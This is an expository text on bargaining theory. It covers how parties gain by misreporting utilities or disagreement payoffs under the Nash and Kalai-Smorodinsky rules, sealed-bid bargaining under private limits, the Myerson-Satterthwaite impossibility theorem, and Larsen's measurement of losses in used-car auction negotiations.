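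Changes that nobody foresaw are harder to deal with. When A accepted the risk of getting no computer time, A knew both possible cases and thought the gamble worthwhile. A principal whose aims change unexpectedly never accepted such a gamble, and her agent may hold her to a deal that serves a utility function she no longer has. A clause that lets her revise the agent's instructions would solve this, but she could also invoke it whenever the terms disappointed her. If A claimed to value an hour four times as much as before, the other side couldn't verify this the way it can verify that A's data have arrived.

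## What does a principal gain by misreporting her utility?

An arbiter who applies the Nash solution must rely on each principal to report how much she dislikes risk and how badly she needs a deal. Economists model the temptation to lie as a distortion game. Each principal reports a utility function, the arbiter chooses an agreement as if the reports were true, and each principal judges the result by her true utility. The results also apply to a principal who openly gives her agent a goal that differs from her own, because this has the same effect as a false report.

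The simplest model assumes that the parties know each other's true utilities but that the rule uses only their reports. A party can then misreport her attitude to risk, which is reflected in the curvature of her utility function, or the value she places on having no deal, which sets the disagreement point. Lying about the disagreement point can take much more from an honest opponent than lying about risk.

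### Pretending not to mind risk

In the $100 division, the risk-averse B can get $50 instead of $33.33 by claiming to be risk-neutral, as A is. A can't tell the same lie, because A's true utility is already a straight line. The usual distortion game allows only concave reports, in which each extra dollar is worth no more than the last. This restriction makes sense if everyone knows that the parties don't enjoy gambling.

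Crawford and Varian (1979) showed in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* that with a single good to divide, reporting a straight-line utility function is B's dominant strategy. We can prove this from the fact that at the Nash solution, one more dollar raises both parties' reported gains by the same percentage.

Suppose that B reports a concave function v, with v(0) = 0, and gets y dollars. One more dollar raises B's reported gain by the proportion v′(y)/v(y). Because v is concave, its slope at y is no greater than its average slope up to y, which is v(y)/y. Therefore

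v′(y)/v(y) ≤ 1/y

The right-hand side is the proportion for a straight-line report. If B switches to that report, another dollar raises B's gain by at least as large a percentage as before, while A's percentage stays the same. Moving money from A to B then raises the product or leaves it unchanged, so B gets at least y. With the square-root report, both percentages are 1.5% when B has $33.33. The straight-line report raises B's to 3%, and the arbiter moves money to B until both are 2%, at $50 each.

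If both parties report linear utility functions, they split the money equally whatever their true attitudes to risk. The more risk-averse party gains, because truthful reports would have given it less than half. Misreporting in the same way also helps B under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, where it raises B's share from $38.20 to $50. The misreport causes no inefficiency, since any fixed division of the $100 is efficient for these two people.

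Yakar Kannai had found a similar result in 1977 for bargaining over several goods when everyone knows how each party ranks the possible bundles. A party can then lie only about her attitude to gambles, and she should report the least concave utility function that fits her ranking.

### Pretending to enjoy it

Someone who is willing to lie about disliking risk might also claim to like it. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, allows such reports. If B is honest, A could report the function

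1 − √(1 − x/100)

in which each extra dollar is worth more than the last. On a scale from 0 to 1, B's honest utility is √(y/100). The two reported utilities then always add up to 1, so their product is largest when each is ½. That gives A $75 and B only $25.

B still gets half of the highest utility in B's own report. The Nash rule guarantees each party in a two-party bargain at least this much if the feasible set is convex and no possible deal is worse than disagreement for either party. The proof uses the curve through the Nash solution along which the product of the two parties' utilities is constant. The tangent to this curve at the solution meets each party's axis at twice the utility that the solution gives that party. The whole feasible set lies on or below the tangent, so neither party could have got more than double.

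Under the guarantee, each party's report sets the least that party can get in an ordinary agreement. A's report reaches half its maximum only at $75, so A's minimum is $75. B's report is a straight line, so B's minimum is $50. These minimums add up to $125, more than the $100 available, and the feasible set is no longer convex. In Gómez's game, a coin toss then decides which party gets the whole $100.

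Gómez shows that an efficient division can be an equilibrium outcome if both parties truly like it at least as much as the coin toss. In the example, B can get anything from $25 to $50. Whoever can commit to a report first can choose the division, an advantage that doesn't exist when each side has a dominant report.

The coin toss can itself be an equilibrium. B would get $25 by giving in to A's demand, and A would get $50 by giving in to B's. Each amount is worth the same to its recipient as the toss, so neither gains by giving in. Yet both would prefer a certain $60 for A and $40 for B. Crawford and Varian's equal split and its efficiency therefore depend on someone being able to reject reports that claim a taste for gambling.

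### Several goods

When there are several goods and the parties' rankings are not public, a party can also lie about which goods she wants. Her best report then depends on what the other side reports. But Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, showed that the lies can lead to the outcome of a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, in which everyone gets the same budget and prices adjust until the parties' purchases exactly use up the goods. In Sobel's version, no one can plan to buy more of a good than exists.

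Suppose that two families can share a beach house and a mountain cabin, each available for 30 days, and that neither can use them without an agreement. If b and m are a family's days at the beach and in the mountains, their utilities are

- family A: b^(2/3) · m^(1/3)
- family B: √(b^(1/3) · m^(2/3))

Family A prefers the beach and family B the mountains, and the square root makes B more risk-averse.

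| | A's beach days | A's mountain days | B's beach days | B's mountain days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports, Nash solution | 24 | 15 | 6 | 15 |
| Equal-income market | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

In the market, a day costs the same in either house and each family can afford 30 days. A spends two thirds of its budget at the beach and B one third.

The families can reach this result through an arbiter if both falsely report that all days are equally valuable. By B's report, the most it could get is 60 days, and the Nash rule gives B at least half of that, whatever A reports. That leaves at most 30 days for A, and the best 30 for A are 20 at the beach and 10 in the mountains. Under these reports many divisions tie, but in Sobel's game the parties also submit rules for breaking ties, so they can select this division. The same reasoning applies to B, so neither family can gain by changing its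 report. In effect, each family's false report sets the prices at which the other can obtain days.

B gains and A loses compared with honest reporting, because B's risk aversion no longer gets it a worse deal. Both outcomes in the table are efficient, since no exchange of days would make both families better off.

Sobel's theorem shows that the market outcomes are equilibria under a class of rules that includes the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, but it doesn't rule out other equilibria. According to Gómez, Sobel also found equilibria in which the reports are not straight lines. Sobel's later paper, *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, extends the result to any number of parties under a rule that rescales their utilities and adds them up. It also gives conditions under which the market outcomes are the only equilibrium outcomes, unless parties choose their reports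 at random.

### Many parties and public goods

Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, considers any number of parties who already own goods and keep them if the talks fail. According to the reported utilities, the bargaining rule must be efficient and leave nobody worse off than with her own goods, as the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions do. Kıbrıs proves that every market equilibrium, in which the parties trade what they own at common prices, is also an equilibrium of the distortion game, in which each party chooses what utility to report.

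Suppose everyone else reports a linear utility that values each good at its market price. The rule must then leave each of them with goods worth at least as much, at those prices, as what they brought. What remains for you is therefore worth at most what you brought, so no report can get you more than you could buy in the market.

Kıbrıs also finds that equilibria with straight-line reports always lead to market outcomes in a two-party exchange. For larger groups he adds the assumption of interiority, meaning that people prefer any bundle with some of every good to any bundle that lacks one. If two parties reported different relative values, an efficient rule would leave one of them without some good. That party would do better to report honestly, which guarantees her something at least as good as her original bundle. So in equilibrium all parties must report the same relative values, which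 act as prices.

Interiority excludes buyers who would go without a good if they got enough money, so it rules out utility that is linear in money, as in the holiday sale. William Thomson studied problems of that kind with many parties in the 1980s and found a similar link to markets.

For public goods, the market outcome is a Lindahl equilibrium, in which each party pays a share of the cost and the shares are set so that everyone wants the same amount of the good. Suppose that two towns have $50 million each and can build a flood defence that protects both. If x is the money a town keeps and y is the total they spend on the defence, the towns' utilities are x^0.4 · y^0.6 and x^0.8 · y^0.2 respectively. In the Lindahl equilibrium, the defence costs $40 million, of which the first town pays $30 million (75%) and the second pays $10 million (25%).

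The towns get the same result if they falsely report that each dollar of defence is always worth 75 cents to the first town and 25 cents to the second. Given the second town's report, the rule can't make it pay more than a quarter of the cost. The first must pay the rest, and at that price it wants $40 million of defence. Misreporting therefore doesn't have to leave a public good underfunded.

But it can, and Kıbrıs constructs an equilibrium in which the parties produce nothing although both would gain from the public good. For example, suppose that each of the first dollars spent on defence is worth 60 cents to each town, but each town reports 30 cents. The reports add up to less than a dollar, so the rule provides no defence. If one town alone raised its report enough to change this, it would have to pay at least 70 cents of each dollar for something worth 60 cents to it. Neither town changes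 its report, although together they would gain 20 cents on every dollar. Interiority rules out this failure when the reports are straight lines, because a town would then always pay something to avoid having no defence.

These theorems assume that everyone can see what each party owns, and so what each would keep if the talks failed. Kıbrıs leaves lies about ownership as an open problem.

### Lying about the value of no deal

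A buyer's ceiling is the price at which she is indifferent between a deal and no deal. If she understates it, she overstates how well off she would be without the deal. Under Cognizant's midpoint rule, such lies lead to a very wide range of equilibria even when both sides know the true limits.

Suppose that both parties in the holiday sale state the same limit p, between their true limits of $910 and $1,000. The arbiter then sets the price at p. If the buyer states a higher limit, she still pays at least p, and if she states a lower one, she loses a deal worth 1,000 − p to her. If the seller states a lower limit, he still receives at most p, and if he states a higher one, he loses a deal worth p − 910 to him. Since neither can gain by changing a statement, every price from $910 to $1,000 is an equilibrium. There are 9,001 such prices in whole cents, and at either extreme one side gets the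 whole $90 gain from the sale.

There are also equilibria with no sale. If the buyer states $900 and the seller $1,010, the buyer could get a deal only by paying at least $1,010, and the seller only by accepting at most $900. Both prefer no sale to those terms. This can happen even when they know each other's limits, and private limits make deals harder still.

In the $100 division, B can get at most $50 from an honest A by pretending not to mind risk. If B also invents an outside offer that would still be available if bargaining failed, each invented dollar adds 50 cents to B's share. A false offer of $40 gets B $70, and one of $98 gets B $99.

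A party may be able to raise her apparent disagreement payoff without stating it directly. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (Aziz and Brown, 2020) studies a lottery that assigns five items to five people. Each person says which items she wants, and the disagreement point gives everyone an equal chance of every item. Someone who claims to want more items therefore appears to have a higher disagreement payoff.

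In the example, two people want only item 1, two want only item 2, and the fifth would be happy with any of the other three. If everyone is honest, each of the first four has a 50 per cent chance of the item she wants, 30 percentage points more than her 20 per cent chance at disagreement. Now suppose one of the people who want item 1 claims to want item 2 as well, which raises her apparent chance at disagreement to 40 per cent. The Nash solution here gives all four the same gain, now 25 points, so the liar gets a 65 per cent chance of an item she says she wants, made up of 55 points for item 1 and 10 for item 2.

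Her true utility rises from 1/2 to 11/20, while that of each of the other three falls from 1/2 to 9/20. The lie is also wasteful, because it gives her a 10 per cent chance of getting an item that is useless to her but that two others want.

Aziz and Brown report that when people can say only whether they want an item, neither individuals nor groups can gain by lying under a rule that maximises the product of utilities without subtracting a disagreement point. If people can also report how strongly they want each item, an individual can gain by lying. In another of Aziz and Brown's examples, someone values one item at 10 and the others at 1 each. By claiming that the others are worth 8, she raises her true utility from 10 to about 10.4.

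### Is every bargaining rule maximally vulnerable?

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Lying in negotiations* that every bargaining solution is "maximally vulnerable to lying". Suppose that you report honestly and your opponent knows your utility function. Armstrong calls an outcome admissible if the solution would choose it given your utility function and some utility function that your opponent could report. Your opponent can then get the admissible outcome he likes best by claiming a utility function that leads to it.

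The argument is valid, but how much harm it implies depends on which outcomes are on the list. Armstrong's list for the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions includes every outcome that is better for both parties than disagreement. He adds that it makes little difference if the liar can't change the disagreement point.

In the $100 division, it makes a large difference if everyone knows that both parties want money and get nothing without a deal. An honest A is then guaranteed half of A's highest utility, which is $50. B can't claim that $10 is worse than nothing, so no outcome that gives A less than $50 is on the list.

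In the holiday sale, by contrast, the seller can claim that any price below $999 is worse than no sale. The buyer still gets half of the most she could gain from the deals the seller says are acceptable, but the most she could gain is now one dollar. Armstrong's conclusion is therefore close to right when a liar can misstate how deals compare with no deal, but much too strong when he can misstate only his attitude to risk.

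Armstrong also points out that being able to choose from the list doesn't always help a liar. Under a random dictator rule, a lottery picks one party, who then decides everything, so nobody has a reason to lie. But the rule is inefficient. A and B would toss a coin for the whole $100, even though both would prefer to divide it $60 and $40.

He suggests that only variants of this rule are strategy-proof, meaning that reporting honestly is best whatever the others report, and that rules become easier to exploit as they allow more gains from trade. He doesn't prove either claim. The product rule that Aziz and Brown discuss is a counterexample to the first claim, but only when people report which items they want and nothing else.

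The argument also depends on the liar knowing the honest party's utility. Armstrong says it's unclear how exploitable a rule is if both utilities are hidden. Liu's simulated agent was in the same position as Armstrong's honest party, and it lost its whole share of the surplus after disclosing its limit.

### How much can a liar gain?

In the holiday sale, a lying seller can take the honest buyer's entire $45, but his own gain only doubles, from $45 to $90. Under the Nash rule with two parties, lying can at most double your gain, because an honest report already guarantees you half of the most you could gain from any deal the other side would accept.

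With more parties, this reasoning gives a much weaker limit. In a group of ten, honesty guarantees a party only a tenth of her maximum utility, so lying might multiply her utility by as much as ten. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, prove a stronger limit for voters who divide a budget among projects using the Nash rule, which here maximises the product of their utilities. Lying can at most double a voter's utility, however large the group. In the basic model, a voter's utility is the share of the budget that goes to projects she likes, but the proof covers any concave utility function that is never negative. The rule doesn't subtract disagreement payoffs, so the result doesn't cover lies about them.

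Let p be the division of the budget when all n voters are honest, and q the division after voter i lies. For each voter, divide her true utility under q by her true utility under p. The proof shows that i's ratio can't be more than 2:

1. The ratios of all n voters add up to at most n. If they added up to more, a small move from p towards q would raise the product of the honest utilities, which p was supposed to maximise.
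2. When one voter joins the group, the product of the others' utilities falls by at most a factor of e, about 2.72. This holds whatever she reports, so the product of the other voters' ratios is at least 1/e.
3. If n − 1 positive numbers have a product of at least 1/e, their sum is at least (n − 1) · e^(−1/(n−1)), which is more than n − 2.

The other voters' ratios therefore add up to more than n − 2, which leaves less than 2 for voter i. With two voters, the half guarantee means the honest voter's ratio is at least 1/2, so the liar's is at most 1.5. The seller in the holiday sale can exceed 1.5 only because he can lie about the value of no deal.

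One of Aziz and colleagues' constructions shows how a voter can nearly double her utility by misreporting. Suppose that six residents divide a budget among a library, a park and three road repairs. One resident likes the library and all three repairs, and two others like only the library. Each of the remaining three likes the park and a different pair of repairs. If everyone is honest, the Nash rule gives half the budget to the library and half to the park, and every resident has a utility of 1/2.

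Now the first resident hides that she likes the library. Its two remaining supporters still get it a third of the budget, and the rule gives a sixth to each of the other four projects. She likes everything except the park, so her true utility is 5/6. She gains because the others pay for a project that she also enjoys. With 20 residents in the same pattern, the lie raises her utility from 1/2 to 19/20.

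Other rules are far easier to exploit. The maximum payment rule gives every voter an equal share of the budget. It then finds the most popular project, spends its supporters' shares on it, removes those voters and repeats. In an example with 22 voters, one voter raises her utility from 2/22 to 10/22 by pretending to like a second project, and the possible gain grows with the number of voters. Under an egalitarian rule, which helps the worst-off voter first, the possible gain grows with the number of projects.

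Aziz and colleagues also prove that no rule can have a limit below 2 if it guarantees, as the Nash rule does, that voters who all like the same project get an average utility at least equal to their share of the electorate. Even if voters lie together, no group can more than double the utility of every member under the Nash rule.

In simulated elections, Aziz and colleagues found that some voter could almost always gain by lying under the Nash rule, but that the gains were never large. They suggest that a small enough gain may not be worth the effort of learning what the others want and working out a useful lie.

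## How much agreement is lost when each side's limits are private?

Buyers and sellers who use Cognizant's midpoint rule usually don't know each other's limits. Chatterjee and Samuelson's *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983) analyses how much each side will misstate its limit when both submit sealed offers and can only guess the other's limit.

### How far will each side go?

The buyer would pay at most v, and the seller would accept no less than c. In the simplest case, v and c are independent, each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and both parties are risk-neutral. The buyer bids b, the seller asks s, and any deal is priced at the midpoint of b and s.

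We can look for an equilibrium in which each party's offer is a straight-line function of its limit. The seller's possible asks are then evenly spaced above some lowest ask, L. The buyer's chance of a deal is proportional to b − L. The asks that lead to a deal average (b + L)/2, so the price averages (3b + L)/4, and her expected gain is proportional to

(b − L) · (v − (3b + L)/4)

A higher bid makes a deal more likely but less profitable for the buyer. If he values the good at v and the lowest ask is L, his expected profit is highest when he bids b = 2v/3 + L/3. The seller faces the same trade-off in reverse, so if his cost is c and the highest bid is H, his best ask is s = 2c/3 + H/3.

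L is what a seller with a limit of 0 asks, so L = H/3. H is what a buyer with a limit of 1 bids, so H = 2/3 + L/3. These two equations give L = 1/4 and H = 3/4, and the equilibrium is:

- the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12;
- the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4.

A buyer who would pay at most 1 therefore bids only 3/4. The understatement shrinks as the buyer's limit falls, and a buyer whose limit is 1/4 bids exactly 1/4. Buyers with lower limits never trade, because no seller asks for less than 1/4.

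The bid reaches the ask only if v − c is at least 1/4. If both sides were honest, they would trade half the time, and the expected gain, counting failed talks as zero, would be 1/6. In equilibrium they trade with probability 9/32. A gain of size g has density 1 − g, so the expected gain falls to

∫ g(1 − g) dg, from g = 1/4 to g = 1, which is 9/64

The parties obtain about 84 per cent of the maximum gains even though they miss 44 per cent of the worthwhile deals, because the deals they miss have the least to share.

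The midpoint rule has other equilibria. In one, each party states exactly 1/2 if its true limit allows that price, and otherwise makes an offer that nobody will accept. A buyer who expects the seller to do this can't do better than to do the same. In another, every buyer bids 0 and every seller asks 1.

| Behaviour under the midpoint rule | Chance of trade | Expected gain | Share of the maximum |
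|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest (not an equilibrium) | 1/2 | 1/6 | 100% |
| Linear equilibrium | 9/32 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Both insist on 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Bids of 0, asks of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

### What this means for the arbiter

Suppose that in the holiday sale each side knows only that the other's limit is somewhere between $600 and $1,200, with every figure equally likely. In the linear equilibrium, a buyer with a true ceiling of $1,000 states about $917, and a seller with a true floor of $910 states about $957. Because the buyer's stated figure is below the seller's, the arbiter returns "no agreement", and the $90 gain from trade is lost. The catalogue price of $1,050 doesn't affect this result, because no buyer would state more than that.

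To reach a deal, the parties need a gap between their limits of at least a quarter of the range, or $150 here. If they knew that both limits lay between $800 and $1,100, a gap of $75 would be enough and the deal would go through. So public information about typical costs and prices can save deals even if the exact limits stay secret.

When the arbiter returns "no agreement" in the uniform example, there is still a 30 per cent chance (7/23) that a deal would have benefited both sides. Each side therefore has a reason to try again with a better offer. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) points out that this equilibrium requires the parties to commit to walking away even from gains that both know about. If they expected a second round, they would have less reason to make a good offer in the first. Hodjat's restriction on repeated hotel negotiations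 would therefore also help make first offers serious.

### The revelation principle

The arbiter's designer might hope that some other procedure would lose fewer deals. There are endless procedures to consider, with any number of rounds, messages and deadlines. Economists avoid searching through them by using the revelation principle, which Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, explains with an imaginary mediator whom everyone trusts:

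1. Take any bargaining procedure and any equilibrium of it. The equilibrium specifies what each party does for every limit it might have.
2. The mediator asks each party, in private, for its true limit.
3. She works out what a party with that limit would have done in the equilibrium, including any lies.
4. She carries out the outcome that these moves would have produced.

Suppose a buyer with a limit of 0.9 tells the mediator 0.6. She gets what she would have got in the original procedure by behaving like a buyer with a limit of 0.6. In equilibrium, that couldn't have been better for her than what she did there. So she has no reason to lie to the mediator, provided the seller is honest too. A rule with this property is called incentive compatible.

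For the linear equilibrium, the mediator would approve a deal only if v − c is at least 1/4, at a price of (v + c + 1/2)/3. It could then tell both sides to enter their true limits, but it would make the same deals at the same prices as in that equilibrium, because it would do the understating and overstating for them. It would also need the probability distribution of each side's limit, which the midpoint rule doesn't require.

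The principle makes it much easier to show that a result is impossible, because if no honest rule can achieve it, no equilibrium of any procedure can either.

Myerson's example shows why a rule that keeps both sides honest may have to block deals that would benefit both. An object is worth $0 or $80 to a seller and $100 or $20 to a buyer, with each value equally likely, so trade can benefit both unless the values are $80 and $20. Under the midpoint rule, if both were honest, a seller whose value is $0 would sell for $10 or $50, an average of $30. If he claimed $80 instead, he would sell only half the time, but for $90, so he would receive $45 on average.

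The mediator can remove this temptation by sometimes refusing a deal when one side reports the less flexible value ($80 for the seller or $20 for the buyer). Suppose she approves such deals five times in six, at the price that leaves that side with no gain, and still sets $50 when both are flexible. The flexible seller now expects $33.33 whether or not he lies, but one worthwhile deal in nine fails.

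### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that some loss is unavoidable under quite general conditions. One seller has a single object, and there is one buyer. Both are risk-neutral, each knows only their own limit, and the two limits are statistically independent. Each limit could be anywhere in some interval, and the two intervals overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile. No rule can then meet all four of these requirements:

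- The rule is incentive compatible.
- Nobody who knows their own limit expects to lose by taking part.
- No money comes from outside.
- The parties trade whenever the buyer's limit is above the seller's, and never when it is below.

The proof depends on how much expected gain a rule must leave each party so that neither benefits from misreporting. A buyer with a limit of 0.61 can report 0.60 and get the object as often, and on the same terms, as a buyer whose limit is 0.60, but the object is worth 0.01 more to her. To keep her honest, the rule must give her an expected gain that exceeds the 0.60 buyer's by at least 0.01 times the 0.60 buyer's chance of trading. The 0.60 buyer could also report 0.61, so the difference can be at most 0.01 times the 0.61 buyer's chance of trading. The buyer's expected gain must therefore grow with her limit v at a rate equal to her chance of trading.

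In the uniform example, if trade takes place whenever v is above c, a buyer with limit v trades with probability v. Her expected gain must be at least

∫ t dt, from t = 0 to t = v, which is v²/2

and this averages 1/6 over all possible buyers. By the same reasoning, the seller must expect at least (1 − c)²/2, which also averages 1/6. To keep both honest, the rule would have to hand out an average of 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6.

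For other distributions, the shortfall is

∫ Pr(c < t) · Pr(v > t) dt

taken over the part where the two intervals overlap. It is above zero whenever they overlap.

Longer haggling would not help either. Ausubel and colleagues explain that if both sides discount the future at the same rate, a delayed deal is equivalent in the proof to a deal with a lower probability of happening. The theorem therefore also covers offers and counter-offers over any length of time.

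### The best that any rule can do

The same accounting gives the best possible rule for the uniform example. Let p be the probability that a rule approves a deal between a buyer with limit v and a seller with limit c. Every chance of trading that the rule gives a buyer with limit v also raises the gain it must leave to all buyers with higher limits, who make up a proportion 1 − v of the total. Every chance it gives a seller with limit c raises the gain of all sellers with lower limits, a proportion c. The gains from trade must cover both amounts:

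E[(v − c) · p] ≥ E[(1 − v) · p] + E[c · p]

Rearranging this gives E[(v − c − 1/2) · p] ≥ 0, so the gain from completed deals must average at least 1/2.

If the parties traded whenever v is above c, the average gain per deal would be only 1/3. Dropping the smallest deals first raises the average with the least loss of total gain. If the rule blocks every deal worth less than g, the remaining deals have an average gain of 1/3 + 2g/3, which reaches 1/2 when g is 1/4.

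The linear equilibrium has exactly this gap, so in this example no procedure can have an equilibrium with a higher expected gain than the midpoint rule's 84 per cent. The midpoint rule isn't optimal for every distribution of limits, and here it reaches 84 per cent only if the parties play the linear equilibrium rather than a worse one.

### Outside money and prior commitment

An outside sponsor could recover all the lost deals. For example, the buyer could pay the seller's stated limit while the seller receives the buyer's, so that neither can improve their own price by lying. The sponsor would pay the difference, v − c, on every deal, an average of 1/6 per negotiation. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy would be enough. The lost deals are worth only about 0.026 per negotiation, although the parties would keep the rest of the subsidy.

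A middleman may also take a profit. Myerson and Satterthwaite find that a broker who controls the only channel between the two sides earns most by allowing a deal only if the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. The chance of a trade is then one in eight, and half of the possible gains are lost. A marketplace that made its money from the spread between buyers' and sellers' prices would have a similar reason to block deals.

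Another way to avoid losing agreements is to drop the requirement that nobody expects to be worse off once they know their own limit. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already found rules that give both sides a reason to report honestly and achieve every worthwhile deal without a subsidy, but someone who knows their limit may prefer not to take part. Such a rule could suit two firms that sign a binding contract before they learn their costs.

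### Different kinds of private information

If the intervals don't overlap, a fixed price is enough. For example, if everyone knows that the buyer would pay at least $950 and the seller would accept $940, they can always trade at $945. Gaps within the intervals can help too. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's limit is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. They trade at a price of 2 if both agree, which happens exactly when a deal is worthwhile. But if every value between each side's two possible limits has even a small probability density, full efficiency becomes impossible again.

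Ausubel and colleagues list other exceptions. The theorem concerns uncertainty about what the object is worth, so it doesn't apply if the parties know each other's limits and are unsure only how patient the other side is. If the two limits are correlated, efficient trade may be possible, because a rule can use one party's report as evidence about the other's limit. The theorem also depends on the assumption that both parties are risk-neutral.

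More agreement can be lost when one side's private information also affects what the deal is worth to the other. Suppose that a used car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer as to its seller, but only the seller knows its condition. If the seller's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, sellers who would accept a price of 0.8 have cars worth 0.4 to them on average, and 0.6 to the buyer. At any price, the average car on offer is worth less to the buyer than the price, so nobody trades, although both sides could gain from the sale of every car. Ausubel and colleagues report that no other mechanism would produce any trade unless the car were worth at least twice as much to the buyer as to the seller.

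### Many traders and shared ownership

With more traders, each has less influence on the price and less reason to lie. Ausubel and colleagues describe a market with m buyers and m sellers in which the price balances stated supply and demand. Each trader's misreporting shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, and the inefficiency in proportion to 1/m². In the uniform example, a market with six buyers and six sellers realises 99.31 per cent of the possible gains. Cognizant's arbiter doesn't get this benefit because it sets a price for one buyer and one seller at a time. A version that pooled many orders for the same holiday could.

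Whether full efficiency is possible also depends on how ownership is divided at the start. In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987), several partners own shares of an asset that one of them should take over, such as a family house after a divorce. Their values are independent draws from the same distribution. Full efficiency is possible if no partner's share is too large, and always possible if the shares are equal. It is impossible if one person owns everything, as in the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem.

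A seller gains by overstating the asset's value and a buyer by understating it, but a partner doesn't yet know which she will be. Suppose that two people own half each and their values are uniform between 0 and 1. Both report a value, and whoever reports more buys the other's half for a third of that report. If a partner with value v reports r, she expects

(1 − r²)/6 + r(v − r/3) = 1/6 + rv − r²/2

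The first term is what she receives when she sells, and the second is her gain when she buys. The total is largest when r = v, so she does best by reporting her true value. Doing so gives her 1/6 + v²/2, which is always more than the v/2 that her half is worth to her.

Cramton and colleagues find that two partners with uniformly distributed values can dissolve their partnership efficiently as long as neither owns more than about 79 per cent. Their work began with the American communications regulator's plan to allocate cellular-telephone licences by lottery. They argue that a lottery is inefficient even if the winner can resell, because it creates a single owner, and that the applicants would do better to own the licence jointly and then bid for it among themselves.

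### A measurement from used-car auctions

Few real markets look like the uniform distribution. Larsen (2020) measured the loss in negotiations between American car dealers and the companies that sell to them in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*. His data cover 133,523 attempts by dealers to sell a car and 131,443 by banks, rental companies and other large sellers at six wholesale auction houses between January 2007 and March 2010.

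Each seller sets a secret reserve price before the auction. If the highest bid is below it, the auction house can telephone the seller, who may accept the bid, end the talks or make a counter-offer. The house then calls the bidder with any counter-offer, and the calls alternate until one side accepts or gives up.

Larsen couldn't see anyone's true limit, so he estimated the distribution of buyers' values from the auction prices and used sellers' responses to the first offer to set upper and lower bounds on their values. A seller who accepts $6,000 can't value the car at more than that, and one who walks away can't value it at less. He then compared the actual deals with two benchmarks: trade whenever the buyer values the car more than the seller does, and the best rule that the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem allows.

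| | Cars sold by dealers | Cars sold by large sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Gains lost per negotiation | $422–1,139 | $223–834 |
| Share of possible gains lost | 17–23% | 12–20% |
| Share of failed talks in which a deal was worthwhile | 49–64% | 58–69% |

The talks failed about 35 per cent of the time in both groups. But for the dealers' cars, the best possible rule would lose only $9 to $59 per negotiation, and the deals it would miss are worth very little. The unavoidable loss is small because the buyer values the car more than the seller does in 82 to 87 per cent of these negotiations, compared with half in the uniform example.

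Most of the loss therefore comes from how people actually bargain. Larsen suggests that they may be playing one of the worse equilibria, or that alternating offers may be inefficient in every equilibrium. The theoretically best rule may also be impractical, since whoever runs it must know how both sides' values are distributed, and the traders must understand that it is in their interest to report their values honestly. He adds that all these problems stem from private information and might disappear without it.

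The estimates assume that, given what everyone can see of a car, its value to the buyer is unrelated to its value to the seller. They also apply to bargaining with the highest bidder. Larsen estimates that 39 to 45 per cent of the possible gains would be lost if the seller bargained with a randomly chosen buyer instead, so holding an auction first seems to reduce the loss considerably.

Larsen cites laboratory experiments by Kathleen Valley and colleagues in which communication allowed bargainers to do better than the theoretical maximum. The results are consistent with the theorem, which assumes that people care only about their own gains and will misrepresent their limits whenever that benefits them. In practice, some people also care about the other side, and some are bad at pretending.

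## Which rules make honest reports the best choice, and what do they cost?

The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem rules out a perfect procedure when the parties' limits are private, so a designer has to choose among imperfect ones. She can look for the fairest rule that makes honest reports each party's best choice. If the parties know each other's utilities but she doesn't, she can have them make a series of moves instead of reporting them. She can also remove the gain from lying by taking goods or money away from the parties.

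### A Nash product over every type

In Myerson's example from the last section, an object is worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $100 or $20 to the buyer, with each value equally likely. Economists call each possible version of a party a type. A seller who values the object at $0 and a buyer who values it at $100 are flexible types, and the other two are inflexible. Myerson's mediator always lets two flexible parties trade at $50. When a flexible party meets an inflexible one, a deal creates a total gain of only $20. The mediator approves that deal with probability q, at a price that gives the flexible party y dollars of the gain.

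A flexible party who claims to be inflexible gives up the deals with inflexible opponents, but takes 100 − y instead of 50 from the flexible ones, with probability q. Honesty is the better choice if

½ · q · y + ½ · 50 ≥ ½ · q · (100 − y)

which means that q can be at most 25/(50 − y). The mediator can still choose y:

| y | q | A flexible type expects | An inflexible type expects | Worthwhile deals lost |
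|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 5/6 | $33.33 | $0 | 1 in 9 |
| $10 | 5/8 | $28.13 | $3.13 | 1 in 4 |
| $0 | 1/2 | $25.00 | $5.00 | 1 in 3 |

The flexible types prefer the first rule and the inflexible types the last. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a way to settle such conflicts in 1972. They multiplied the expected gains of all the types, each raised to the power of its probability:

∏ Uᵢ(t)^pᵢ(t), over both parties i and all their types t

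Harsanyi and Selten applied this generalised Nash product to the equilibria of one bargaining game. Myerson's (1977) working paper *Incentive Compatability and the Bargaining Problem*, published in 1979, applied it to all incentive compatible rules. By the revelation principle, these rules cover the equilibria of every possible procedure.

In the example, the product is the flexible type's expected gain times the inflexible type's. It is 0 for the first rule, about 88 for the second and 125 for the third. The third rule has the largest product, so it is the solution, although it loses the most deals.

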